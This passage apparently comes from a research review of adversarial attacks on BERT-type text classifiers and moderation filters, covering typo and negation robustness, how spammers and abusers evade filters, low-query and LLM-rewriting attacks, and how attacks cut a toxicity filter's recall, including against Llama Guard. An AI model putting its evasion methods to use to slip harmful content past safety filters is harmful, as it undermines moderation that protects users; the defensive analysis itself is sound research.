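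*Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested event detection in Bangla, including on text with real errors from automatic speech transcription. BERT-type encoders trained only on clean news beat large generative models on clean text, but their performance fell much more when the text contained transcription or spelling errors. Adding noisy examples to their training data significantly narrowed the gap. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from the training data, and an operator who expects messy text can reduce it.

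People also reword texts without making mistakes. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, measured the effect using Wikipedia's edit history. They took question-answering tests based on Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced each paragraph with a later version that still contained the answer. A standard BERT model's score fell by 0.87% of its original value on one test and 0.49% on another. The largest drop for any of the 16 encoders, even on the answerable questions alone, was 3.06%.

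These small averages are net figures, since some edits turned wrong answers into right ones. Careful copy-editing sometimes caused errors, and vandalism sometimes helped. An edit's position mattered more than its purpose. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases that every model still got right, but in only 34.5% of those where an edit made at least one model answer wrongly. The task was to find an answer in a paragraph, so the percentages may not apply to classifiers. But the edits are real rewording by people who weren't thinking about models, and on average the edits did little harm.

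### Negation

Some of BERT's highest failure rates in CheckList are on short sentences with a negation. The table shows some of the sentiment tests for BERT and RoBERTa.

| What the test checks | Example | BERT fails | RoBERTa fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism | "The food is not poor." | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% |
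| Negated praise after an aside | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| The writer's view against other people's | "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." | 38.8% | 30.0% |

BERT failed even more often, 98.4% of the time, on negated neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private". But it also failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences without a negation, because its training data contained only positive and negative labels. The high failure rate therefore reflects the missing neutral label rather than the negation.

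These rates don't measure how often BERT fails on real text. About 18% of the film-review sentences in a standard validation set contain negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly, compared with 92.7% of all the sentences, which implies an error rate of 8.5% with negation and about 7% without. Real reviewers often repeat an opinion, and most don't put the decisive "wasn't" at the end. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose to print sentiment tests with high failure rates.

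Still, "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is ordinary English. A company that used this BERT model to sort customer comments would probably get most sentences of that form wrong, even without an attacker. The commercial sentiment services that Ribeiro and colleagues tested in November 2019 did no better, failing 90% to 100% of the cases in the same test. How many errors this causes in practice depends on how often customers write such sentences.

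None of these tests covers dialect. The results for typos are a poor substitute, because a typo is usually a one-off, while dialect spelling and grammar recur throughout a speaker's writing. A classifier with a low overall error rate could therefore still misclassify the same people's writing repeatedly.

### Small edits that change the right answer

Adversarial examples show where a classifier changes its answer when it shouldn't, but a classifier can also fail to change its answer when it should. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested for this second failure in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* by making small edits that reverse the correct label, such as changing "the premise is promising" to "the premise is perfect" as part of turning a bad review into a good one. They wrote the edits without looking at any model's answers, so that the test wouldn't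 be tailored to one model's mistakes.

BERT classified 93.8% of the original long film reviews correctly but only 84.2% of the 488 edited ones. It got both versions right for 77.8% of the pairs. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edited texts were not simply harder. A drop of about ten points without an adversarial search is evidence of a real weakness. It doesn't quite measure how often BERT fails on ordinary writing, though, because Gardner and colleagues designed the edits to probe the boundary between the classes.

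Newer models have largely overcome this problem for film reviews. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models, not including BERT itself, and the best classified 95.7% of the edited reviews correctly. But when models had to recognize paraphrases in deliberately confusing sentence pairs, the best accuracy was only 50.9%.

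### Unfamiliar topics

Gupta and colleagues also tested models on texts from a different source than their training data, such as another kind of review. For 14 pairs of training and test collections, at least one model with over 90% accuracy on familiar texts lost at most three points on unfamiliar ones. Losses were larger for many other pairs, including almost all of those for checking claims and recognizing paraphrases. An operator can't assume that a classifier will stay accurate when the subject changes, but it often does in sentiment analysis, where researchers have tested word-substitution attacks most.

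Unfamiliar texts and adversarial texts also differ from each other inside the network. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022), Chiang and Lee measured how far the numbers computed for a text at each of BERT's 12 layers were from those typical of the training data. Texts from another collection stood out from the first layer onward. Texts altered by TextFooler and three other attacks looked normal until about the tenth layer and stood out clearly only in the last two.

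Chiang and Lee's result suggests that BERT fails differently on attacked texts than on new topics, so a high attack success rate gives little reason to expect trouble with new topics. However, the attacked texts included only those BERT got wrong, and the last layers determine its answer, so some abnormality in those layers is to be expected. Chiang and Lee compared the attacked texts with familiar texts in general, most of which BERT gets right. Familiar texts that BERT gets wrong without any attack might show the same abnormality in the last layers, in which case adversarial errors would resemble ordinary ones.

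### Whether reliance on cue words explains both

Even if adversarial texts are rare, they may expose an important weakness. BERT may rely heavily on single words that were associated with one class in its training data. An attack finds the word a prediction depends on and replaces it. If the same reliance causes errors on ordinary text, the attack has revealed a common fault.

BERT's answers clearly depend on a few words, since TextFooler's replacements and Sun and colleagues' typos both did far more damage when applied to the most influential words than to random ones. This isn't necessarily a fault, since human readers would also give more weight to "superb" than to "cast". It becomes a fault when BERT treats a word as a sign of something the word doesn't mean. Gardner and colleagues cite an analysis of SNLI in which "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second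 sentence follows from the first. A model can raise its test score by counting "cat" as evidence that the second sentence doesn't follow, although the word has no bearing on whether it does.

Some of the ordinary errors fit this account. In "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT apparently gives more weight to "awful" than to the words that cancel it.

Reliance on misleading cues explains TextFooler's successes less well. Hauser and colleagues checked which class used each word most often in training, relative to the amount of text in that class. On AG's News, the words TextFooler removed were most typical of the correct class 67% of the time, and the words it inserted 25% of the time, which is chance level with four classes. TextFooler therefore seems mostly to replace a helpful cue with a word that carries little information, often one that BERT rarely saw in training.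 That is a different mistake from giving too much weight to a familiar word like "awful". Reliance on misleading cues better explains the successes of PWWS and BAE, whose replacements were most typical of the correct class only 16% and 9% of the time.

RoBERTa's results also cast doubt on the idea that one weakness causes both kinds of error. If it did, a model that makes far fewer errors of one kind should also make far fewer of the other. RoBERTa fails only 7.2% of the time when the negation comes at the end, compared with 84.8% for BERT. Yet in the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler fooled RoBERTa on 99.4% of long film reviews. RoBERTa's better handling of negation clearly didn't protect it from the attack, although the comparison is rough because the two results come from different training data and different texts.

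The account also implies that different attacks should succeed most easily on the same texts, those whose classification depends on one badly chosen cue. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) used TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and a genetic attack on BERT and three similar models, looking for the smallest change to each text that would alter its classification. The easiest texts differed greatly from one attack to another. Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' different rules for what counts as a small change, which could hide a weakness that all the attacks exploit. But if the ranking of texts depends so much on an attack's rules, a successful attack on a text is poor evidence that ordinary rewording of it would also fool the model.

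## What people who evade text classifiers do

Wordings that mislead a filter are rare, but that is little protection against spammers, who can search for them. How they would search depends on what the text has to achieve and how much they can learn from the filter.

### Spammers, abusers, propagandists and fake reviewers

TextFooler starts from an existing text and has to keep its content. Gilmer and colleagues give a real case with the same constraint, in which pirates stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. The stream has to remain that match, although viewers will put up with odd cropping. Spammers have more freedom because, although their email must deliver an advertisement, they write it themselves and can abandon any draft that the filter blocks. Gilmer and colleagues call such an email a content-constrained input. Some spammers design an image from scratch to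 carry the advertisement.

The table gives four typical cases. Gilmer and colleagues describe the aims of spammers and of people who just want objectionable content to stay up. The other entries are inferences from how such services usually work, and a particular platform may differ.

| Author | What the text has to achieve | Must readers find it natural? | Feedback from the filter | Possible attempts |
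|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | Deliver an advertisement or link, in any wording | Not for an advertisement, but yes for a scam that imitates a bank | Whether a message arrives | Many |
| Abusive commenter | Make the insult recognizable | No | Whether the comment appears | A few before a ban |
| Publisher of false news | Make readers believe a particular claim | Yes | Whether the story gets a warning label or loses reach | Few per story |
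| Fake reviewer | Make shoppers believe a customer wrote it | Yes | Whether the review stays up | Few per account |

TextFooler doesn't fit any of these cases well. It needs a confidence score for every trial text, while people evading a classifier usually learn only whether a text got through. It also needs hundreds of queries, and someone who posted that many versions of an insult would probably lose their account before finding one that worked. Spammers send enough messages to run that many trials, but they also have the least need to keep a particular text, so they have the least reason to use those trials on synonyms.

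Some filters do reveal more. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes an attack on Proofpoint's spam filter. The filter added metadata to the emails it processed, and the attackers used that metadata to build a copy of the filter. They then used the copy to find emails that got past the original. This is called a transfer attack, and it needs few queries to the real filter because the search runs on the copy. Raff and colleagues class the case as a disclosed vulnerability, meaning outsiders reported it to the company and criminals may never have used it. They consider the risk low because other parts of Proofpoint's detection system still worked.

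Other services return scores by design. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, ran a score-based search directly against Perspective, a toxicity detector that news publishers and platforms such as Reddit have adopted.

Evasion also continues after the first success, and the filter's operator can respond. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an evader who always uses the same method gives the operator examples to train on. If the method depends on the current filter, as TextFooler does, the altered texts change with every new version of the filter, so there is no fixed pattern to learn. A filter can probably learn popular misspellings more easily than it can learn to resist a new search for changes that fool it.

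### What turns up in real comments

Le and colleagues collected altered words that people had written in 18.3 million texts. The texts, which included tweets, search queries and comments on Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites, came from nine collections chosen because they contained offensive material. Their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code for its sound. The code keeps the first letter or two, drops later vowels and turns consonants into digits, using the same digit for consonants that sound similar. ANTHRO also treats look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same character. Two spellings count as variants of one word if they have the same code and differ by only a few single-character edits, as "republican" and "republikan" do.

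ANTHRO found more than 600,000 variants. People had split words with hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), repeated letters ("diiirty") and used capitals to make a point ("democRATs"). Many of these writers were probably not trying to evade anything. The version of BERT that Le and colleagues tested ignores capitals, so "democRATs" and "democrats" are identical inputs to it. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of such spellings, distinguishes them from adversarial examples because a human-written alteration need not fool any model.

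Le and colleagues also checked whether people use the spellings that attack programs invent. They had each program generate as many variants as it could for more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for those variants in 34 million news comments. On Reddit, they searched for variants of only five offensive words and counted a variant only if at least 50 different commenters had used it.

| Program | How it alters words | Variants found in news comments | Variants found on Reddit |
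|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Imitates typos, for example by swapping letters | 7.1% of 152,000 | 51.6% of 244 |
| DeepWordBug | Inserts look-alike characters | 0.27% of 19,000 | 0% of 31 |
| VIPER | Adds accents to letters | 0.13% of 19,000 | 3.2% of 31 |
| ANTHRO | Reuses spellings from human-written texts | 55.7% of 29,000 | 82.4% of 323 |

The percentages measure what share of a program's spellings people ever use, not how often they use them. ANTHRO also had an advantage, since all its spellings came from people. Still, 93% of TextBugger's variants never occurred in 34 million comments, although TextBugger is meant to imitate human typos. A program's output is a poor sample of what people write, even when its designers aimed for realism.

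Le and colleagues used a search program to choose among spellings that commenters had invented, based on BERT's scores. With these spellings, BERT missed between 71% and 82% of the abusive texts it had previously caught, depending on the collection. The commenters themselves had no such program.

There is much less evidence on word swaps. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) calls synonym swaps and paraphrases implausible in spam and on social media, and lists nine simpler kinds of alteration, such as shuffled letters and missing spaces. The paper judges what evaders would do without counting what they did. Le and colleagues and *CRYPTEXT* collected only changes in spelling, so their data can't show how common misspellings are compared with word swaps, coded words or plain rewording.

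It would be hard to compare how often evaders misspell words with how often they swap them for other words. A misspelling is visible in the finished text, and readers can usually tell which word it replaced. If a spammer writes "inexpensive" because a filter blocked "cheap", nothing in the email reveals the change. Word swaps could therefore be common without appearing in any collection of altered texts. Coded words complicate the comparison further. Writing "unalive" for "kill" is a word swap of sorts, but it works because a community has agreed on the meaning. A program that looks for similar word vectors would be unlikely to propose "unalive" before many people had used it.

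### What attackers do in other fields

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities compared research on attacks with practice. A gradient shows how much each part of an input raises or lowers a model's score, and calculating it directly requires the model's weights. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients for a real attack. For systems that detect intruders in computer networks, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that the most practical attacks are simple blind changes, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

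This finding suggests that attackers prefer methods that take little effort, and TextFooler takes more effort than retyping a word. But the finding doesn't rule out that they use TextFooler, which computes no gradients. Also, a victim who sees only the finished input may not be able to tell how the attacker produced it.

Raff and colleagues argue that malware authors have little need to attack a virus scanner's machine-learning model, because easily available "packing" tools hide a program's contents from the scanner. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds that people who attack deployed systems have methods other than adversarial examples.

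Whether a company should pay for a hardened model, one trained or changed so that attacks succeed less often, is a separate question. Raff and colleagues answer it with a simple formula. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of all inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost through hardening. Suppose that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the hardened model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then make equally many errors when

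(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *z*

which simplifies to *z* = *A* × *p*. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening reduces errors only if it costs less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need it, especially since training a robust model can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

For a spam filter, the same formula can give the opposite result. If 20% of incoming emails were successful attempts at evasion, hardening would be worthwhile even at a loss of up to 19 points, ignoring the cost of training. The 20% is invented, and not every attempt would succeed, but spam filters face far more attacks than the average model used in business. Raff and colleagues rate evasion by attackers who can query a model but don't have its weights as "realistic", and say that a robust model would be an important defence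 in that case.

Their review of real incidents is weaker evidence about text. Only one of its eight cases concerns a spam filter, and they excluded any incident in their main source that relied on human effort alone, which rules out spammers who reword their messages by hand. The review can therefore show that automated attacks are rarely documented, but not that evasion is rare.

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) warns that a model's resistance to attacks may be a poor guide to its performance in realistic conditions, because attack programs produce texts that seldom occur. But it makes an exception for tasks such as fact-checking, where people have enough motive to look for the rare cases.

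### Whether evasive text has to look natural

Many attack designers assume that their changes to the text must go unnoticed. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argues that a practical attack needs correct grammar, because people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax. Raina and Gales also require that the changes be hard for people to notice.

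In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022), Chen and colleagues reject the requirement that changes to a text go unnoticed. They argue that evaders want to convey a message, and that a clumsy text that does so is still a threat. *Q-FAKER* (2025) adopts more realistic tasks from their security benchmark (disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information), but it still rates the quality of its altered texts partly by fluency and added grammatical errors, a standard Chen and colleagues object to.

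How natural the text must sound depends on who reads it, as with the plagiarised essay and the pirated document. Someone who wants to buy what a spammer is selling won't mind clumsy wording, and an insult works if its target recognizes it, however odd the spelling. In these cases, Chen and colleagues have the better argument, and the human ratings that count against TextFooler matter much less. But a fake review is useless if shoppers don't believe that a customer wrote it, and respondents to Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey found most of TextFooler's reviews suspicious.

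A grammar checker could still catch a clumsy text that readers accept, but it would also raise false alarms, since many harmless comments contain bad grammar.

Evaders who accept clumsy text can use the output of word-substitution attacks such as TextFooler, but they can also use misspellings, which take no queries or word vectors to produce. Accepting clumsy text therefore helps word-substitution attacks less than it seems to. Where readers demand natural text, the evader can write a new version by hand or have a language model do it. Word-substitution attacks have the greatest advantage for someone who has to send particular texts in large numbers, with small changes and no person checking them. Such evaders may exist, but they are a small part of the group that warnings about spam and abuse are usually about.

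### Misinformation tests

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced BODEGA, a framework for testing attacks on classifiers that judge whether a text is credible. Its tasks are closer to real evasion than classifying film reviews is. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) lists four: recognizing propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against evidence, detecting rumours in Twitter threads and identifying hyperpartisan news articles. It uses BERT as one of its target models. The BODEGA paper also examines how many queries an attack needs and whether it gets easier when the attacker can choose which texts to alter, as a propagandist with several stories ready could.

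BODEGA's scoring is less realistic than its tasks. The score for an altered text is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

The score multiplies three parts. Confusion records whether the classifier changed its answer, semantic similarity comes from a model that compares the meanings of the two texts, and character similarity depends on how many single-character edits separate them. Suppose a word swap and a complete rewording both fool the classifier and both get 0.8 for meaning. If the swap gets 0.95 for characters and the rewording 0.3, their scores are 0.76 and 0.24, though a propagandist would have no reason to prefer the swap. The score therefore favours small changes even when an evader is free to make large ones, although researchers can also report the three parts separately.

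### An attack with 27 queries

Query limits are a weaker obstacle than TextFooler's figures suggest. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, did most of the search in advance. They took 200 frequent words from a collection of film reviews, ran a modified TextFooler on reviews that contained them, and recorded which replacements changed the classifier's answer. They scored each replacement mainly by how far it lowered confidence in the correct label, how often it flipped the answer and how well it preserved meaning. To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring replacements one after another until the answer changes or it has tried 30, then undoes any that weren't needed.

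On 1,000 film reviews, the best version fooled BERT 99.70% of the time, using an average of 27.49 queries. TextFooler succeeded 99.01% of the time with 106.73 queries. Five English teachers gave the altered reviews their original label about 96% of the time, but often called them "clunky" or "unnatural".

The average excludes the preparation, which involved at least 100,000 attacks, though the paper's description of its size is not entirely consistent. Even if each of those attacks took only one query, the attacker would have to alter more than about 1,260 reviews, saving 79 queries on each, to make up for the preparation. A spammer might well alter that many, but someone with a single article to place would not.

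Attackers can also prepare without using the target. In another test, Enhos and colleagues collected the replacements from a similar model and then used them on the target. The attack still succeeded 97.73% of the time, with 31.22 queries per review. Once the list of replacements exists, the steps they describe seem to need only the classifier's label, not its confidence. If so, hiding the confidence scores would not stop someone who had a good copy of the filter, or a list from someone who did.

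These numbers may not apply well to a real filter, because the target was probably easy to fool. Enhos and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT on only 1,000 reviews. TextFooler needed about 107 queries against it, compared with 1,134 in Jin and colleagues' test on the same kind of review. The new attack used about a quarter as many queries as TextFooler, so if that ratio held against Jin and colleagues' model, it would need roughly 290. The tests also used film reviews rather than spam, and Enhos and colleagues warn that slang, emojis and creative spelling on social media could make their replacement scores less reliable.

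### Rewriting with yes-or-no feedback

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack under much stricter limits. The attacker gets ten queries per text and learns only whether the system labeled it true or false. A large language model rewrites the whole text instead of swapping words. After each failure, a second copy of the model reviews the earlier attempts and revises the instructions for the next one.

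The targets were fact-checking systems, not BERT classifiers. These systems look up evidence and compare a claim with it. Three were built on large language models with web search, and the fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that looks for matching words. Bethany and colleagues used 500 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, most of them one or two sentences long. The table compares their attack with a version of it that doesn't revise its instructions and with TextFooler.

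| Target | Rewriting with revised instructions | Rewriting with fixed instructions | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.34% | 35.92% | 2.18% |
| ICL | 30.35% | 20.11% | 3.09% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 14.55% | 1.16% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 95.02% | 23.93% |

TextFooler was tested at a disadvantage. It needs confidence scores, so Bethany and colleagues ran it on a substitute RoBERTa classifier and then tried the results on the real targets. They also limited it to ten queries, too few even to rank the words of a typical claim. The figures show that TextFooler is almost useless under these conditions, but not how it compares with rewriting when both have the access they need. The contrast with Enhos and colleagues' transfer test also suggests that a substitute helps only if it closely resembles the target. The RoBERTa classifier never looks up evidence, so it is a poor substitute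 for a system that does.

ClaimBuster's 97% is less serious than it looks because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as an error, and the system often gave that answer when it couldn't match the new wording to its stored claims. Against the modern systems, even fixed instructions worked 15% to 36% of the time, so much of the danger comes from the rewriting itself rather than from clever use of the feedback.

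The main uncertainty is whether the rewrites kept their meaning. They were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, much harder to read, and full of words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Hedging can change whether a claim is true. "The law raised unemployment" may be false when "the law might have raised unemployment" is defensible, so a fact-checker can be right to treat them differently. Bethany and colleagues screened the rewrites with two similarity measures and a check by GPT-4o, the same model that wrote them. People helped set the similarity thresholds using 200 other pairs of claims, but nobody rated the successful attacks.

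The success rates also combine false claims that the system came to accept as true, which is usually what a propagandist wants, with true claims that it came to reject. About 85% of the statements in the full collection were false, so the first kind probably accounts for most of the successes, though Bethany and colleagues don't report the two separately.

Bethany and colleagues also tested a defence in which a language model simplified each rewritten claim before it reached the fact-checker. This cut the attack's success rate from 40.34% to 20.77% on Verifact and from 19.95% to 10.43% on Perplexity. An attacker who knew about the simplifier might do better, since the researchers designed the defence around patterns they had found in the successful rewrites.

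The attack costs 30 to 50 cents per claim. At Perplexity's success rate of about 20%, each successful rewrite costs $1.50 to $2.50. A propagandist who wants one claim to reach a large audience could easily afford that, but someone who wants to insult a stranger can misspell a word for free.

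## Recall under attack

The operator of a toxic-comment filter wants to know what share of toxic comments it catches, and how far that share falls when some people alter their comments to get through. Studies of attacks seldom report this directly, but readers can often calculate it from the published figures.

### Precision, recall and accuracy

Treat "toxic" as the positive class. A toxic comment that the filter flags is a true positive, and one that it misses is a false negative. A harmless comment that it flags is a false positive, or false alarm, and one that it lets through is a true negative. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the filter flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct:

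recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

In a hypothetical example, a filter receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 are toxic. It flags 450 of the toxic comments and 95 harmless ones. Its recall is 450/500, or 90%, and its precision is 450/545, or 82.6%. It gets 145 comments wrong, so its accuracy is 98.55%.

Now suppose everyone who posts a toxic comment uses an attack that succeeds 80% of the time. Of the 450 toxic comments the filter would have caught, it now misses 360 and catches 90. Recall falls from 90% to 18%, but accuracy falls only to 94.95%, because the filter still classifies 9,405 harmless comments correctly. A filter that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 95%.

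An attacker gains nothing by altering a comment that the filter already misses, so only the caught comments matter:

attacked recall = clean recall × (1 − attack success rate on positives)

Here, recall under attack is 90% × 0.2 = 18%. This calculation requires that the success rate was measured on toxic texts the filter originally caught, and that the altered texts are still toxic. It also assumes that altering a comment the filter missed never causes the filter to catch it, although this can happen if people alter comments without first checking whether the originals get through.

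### When only some authors evade

If *q* is the share of toxic comments that authors alter, the filter's recall in use is a weighted average:

recall in use = (1 − *q*) × clean recall + *q* × attacked recall

| Share of toxic comments altered (*q*) | Toxic comments caught | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 450 | 90.0% | 82.6% | 98.55% |
| 10% | 414 | 82.8% | 81.3% | 98.19% |
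| 50% | 270 | 54.0% | 74.0% | 96.75% |
| 100% | 90 | 18.0% | 48.6% | 94.95% |

At *q* = 10%, the attack lets 36 more toxic comments through, while the filter misses 50 without any attack. The attack causes more misses than the filter's ordinary errors only if *q* exceeds about 14%. In general, the crossover comes at

*q* = (1 − clean recall) / (clean recall × attack success rate)

If a filter has poor recall on clean text, the crossover can be above 100%, meaning that ordinary errors let through more toxic text than the attack would even if everyone used it.

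The weighted average assumes that the filter would have caught the original versions of altered comments as often as any other comments. If people alter a comment only after the filter has blocked it, the filter caught the originals of all 50 altered comments at *q* = 10%, so 40 get through instead of 36, and recall is 82.0%.

Little evidence exists on how large *q* is for real filters, and it may change over time. People have a reason to try again when a comment is blocked and to reuse any wording that works, which they can also share with others. At *q* = 10%, if one author reposts a successful comment 99 times, the filter catches 414 of 599 toxic comments, and recall drops from 82.8% to 69.1%. An operator can lower *q* by banning accounts, or lower the attacks' success rate by training the filter on popular alterations.

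But the operator may not notice the rise. At *q* = 10%, only 9 of the 414 toxic comments the filter catches are altered (about 2%), compared with 41 of the 86 it misses. An operator who looked only at flagged comments would conclude that evasion was about a fifth as common as it is.

### Averages over classes

An attack may cause one kind of error much more easily than the other. In the fake-news test by Jin and colleagues, making real news look fake was much easier than making fake news look real, which is what a propagandist would want. One plausible reason is that clumsy word swaps make any article look less like professional journalism.

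BERT's after-attack accuracy of 19.3% doesn't determine its recall on fake articles. If half the test articles were fake, recall could be anywhere from 0% to 38.6%, so attacks would have succeeded more often than not even in the harder direction. If only a fifth were fake, recall could be as high as 96.5%.

Some studies report recall for each class and then average it across classes, which can also mislead. Two examples come from an attack by a team at Amazon.

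### ToxicTrap

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToxicTrap, a family of attacks that alter only toxic texts the classifier flags, stopping when it labels them benign. The recommended version ranks words much as TextFooler does, then tries similar words and small spelling changes, such as swapped letters and look-alike characters.

The targets included a DistilBERT model trained on Jigsaw, a widely used collection of labelled online comments, and a BERT model that classifies tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. The attack succeeded on 99.3% of the flagged comments and 72.2% of the flagged tweets, using about 48 queries per text. With word swaps alone, it succeeded on 96.8% of the comments and 66.7% of the tweets.

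Bespalov and colleagues don't report recall under attack, but they do report attacking 59.8% of the toxic test comments and 96.6% of the toxic test tweets. Since they attacked only texts that the classifier had flagged, these shares should equal its clean recall. The formula then gives an attacked recall of 0.4% (59.8% × 0.007) for comments and 26.8% for tweets.

The published recall figures are averages over classes. For the comment classifier, the average is 79.4%, which is consistent with a recall of about 60% on toxic comments and 99% on benign ones. An operator who read 79.4% as the share of toxic comments caught would overestimate that share by nearly 20 points. For tweets, the average is 71.0%, about 26 points below the share of toxic tweets that the classifier flagged, presumably because calling a hateful tweet merely offensive lowers the average even though the filter flags the tweet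 either way.

Training the classifier on ToxicTrap's output reduced the attack's success rate on comments to 60.3%. If recall on unaltered comments stayed near 60%, the classifier would catch only about 24% of toxic comments when everyone used the attack.

### Attacks that never query the filter

ToxicTrap gets a score from the target classifier for every trial text, but Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) tested an attacker who has to practise on a different classifier in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*. To learn from real evaders, they also collected 13 million deleted tweets and removed those that existing classifiers recognized as offensive. They expected the remaining 8.5 million to include many offensive tweets that users or moderators had reported, though they concede some had disappeared for other reasons. Training word vectors on these tweets moved evasive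 words closer to the offensive words they could replace.

Rusert and colleagues' main measure is recall, the share of offensive tweets that the classifier labels offensive, though they call it accuracy. They used 240 offensive tweets, and for each target the attacker practised on three other classifiers. The attack cut average recall from 61% to 35% for NULI, a BERT classifier that had won a competition in 2019, and from 69% to 32% for the BERT classifier that came second. For Perspective, it fell from 68% to 41%. When the attacker could practise on the target itself, recall fell almost to zero.

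NULI missed 39% of offensive tweets before the attack, and the attack raised that by 26 percentage points. So even if every author used the attack, it would cause fewer misses than NULI's ordinary errors. On another collection, with 3,002 offensive tweets, NULI's recall was 96% before the attack and 44 points lower under it. There, the attack would cause more misses than ordinary errors once about 9% of authors used it.

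Some alterations backfired. When Rusert and colleagues tried an older trick, adding a space after every character, NULI's recall went up by six points.

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) extended this idea with *TaeBench*, a set of altered texts that anyone can use to test a filter. They ran 25 attack variants, including 20 versions of ToxicTrap as well as TextFooler and PWWS, against three stand-in classifiers, producing 936,742 altered texts. Programs removed duplicates and texts that were ungrammatical, sounded unnatural or no longer seemed toxic, which left 264,672. Zhu and colleagues then sent some of these to four filters that the attacks had never queried.

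The recall figures here are 100% minus the reported miss rates. On Jigsaw comments, altering the text reduced recall from 90.9% to 63.8% for Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and from 56.2% to 22.8% for Llama Guard, a generative model that Meta trained as a safety filter. Recall for OpenAI's moderation service rose slightly on the altered comments, from 75.9% to 78.3%, but fell on altered tweets, from 75.1% to 63.6%.

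The comparison probably understates how much the alterations harmed all of these filters. The attacks started only from comments that a stand-in classifier had flagged, which were probably more blatant than average, whereas the originals also included toxic comments that the stand-ins had missed. The rise for OpenAI's service therefore doesn't mean that the alterations made comments easier to catch.

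### Studies without attacked recall

Two other studies report success rates or accuracy, which only partly determine recall under attack. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, attacked only abusive comments that the classifiers had flagged. Across BERT and two similar models, TextFooler succeeded on 82% of Wikipedia comments, 83% of tweets and 98% of comments from news sites. Without clean recall, the formula gives only upper limits on attacked recall of 18%, 17% and 2%, respectively.

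In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked BERT using the model's weights and flipped its classification of 5,026 of 7,400 Jigsaw comments (67.9%). BERT's accuracy on unaltered comments with the same share of toxic ones was 94.9%, so its accuracy on all 7,400 after the attack was probably about 27%. They report 0.06%, but they calculated this only on comments for which the attack had succeeded, so a figure near zero was inevitable.

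Even that figure is a poor measure of evasion, because only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic. At least 4,443 of the 5,026 flips, or 88%, therefore made harmless comments look toxic. BERT's reported accuracy on clean comments was 78.35% when half were toxic and 94.88% when 7.9% were. Both accuracies fit a classifier with about 59% recall on toxic comments that clears about 98% of harmless ones.

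The table brings together the results for toxic or offensive texts. Figures with an asterisk are calculations from other reported figures.

| Study | Classifier | Texts | Attacker could practise on the target | Clean recall | Attacked recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespalov and colleagues | DistilBERT | Comments | Yes | 59.8%* | 0.4%* |
| Bespalov and colleagues | BERT | Tweets | Yes | 96.6%* | 26.8%* |
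| Rusert and colleagues | NULI (BERT) | Tweets | No | 61% | 35% |
| Rusert and colleagues | Perspective | Tweets | No | 68% | 41% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Detoxify | Comments | No | 90.9% | 63.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | OpenAI moderation | Comments | No | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama Guard | Comments | No | 56.2% | 22.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | BERT and two others | Wikipedia comments | Yes | Not reported | At most 18%* |
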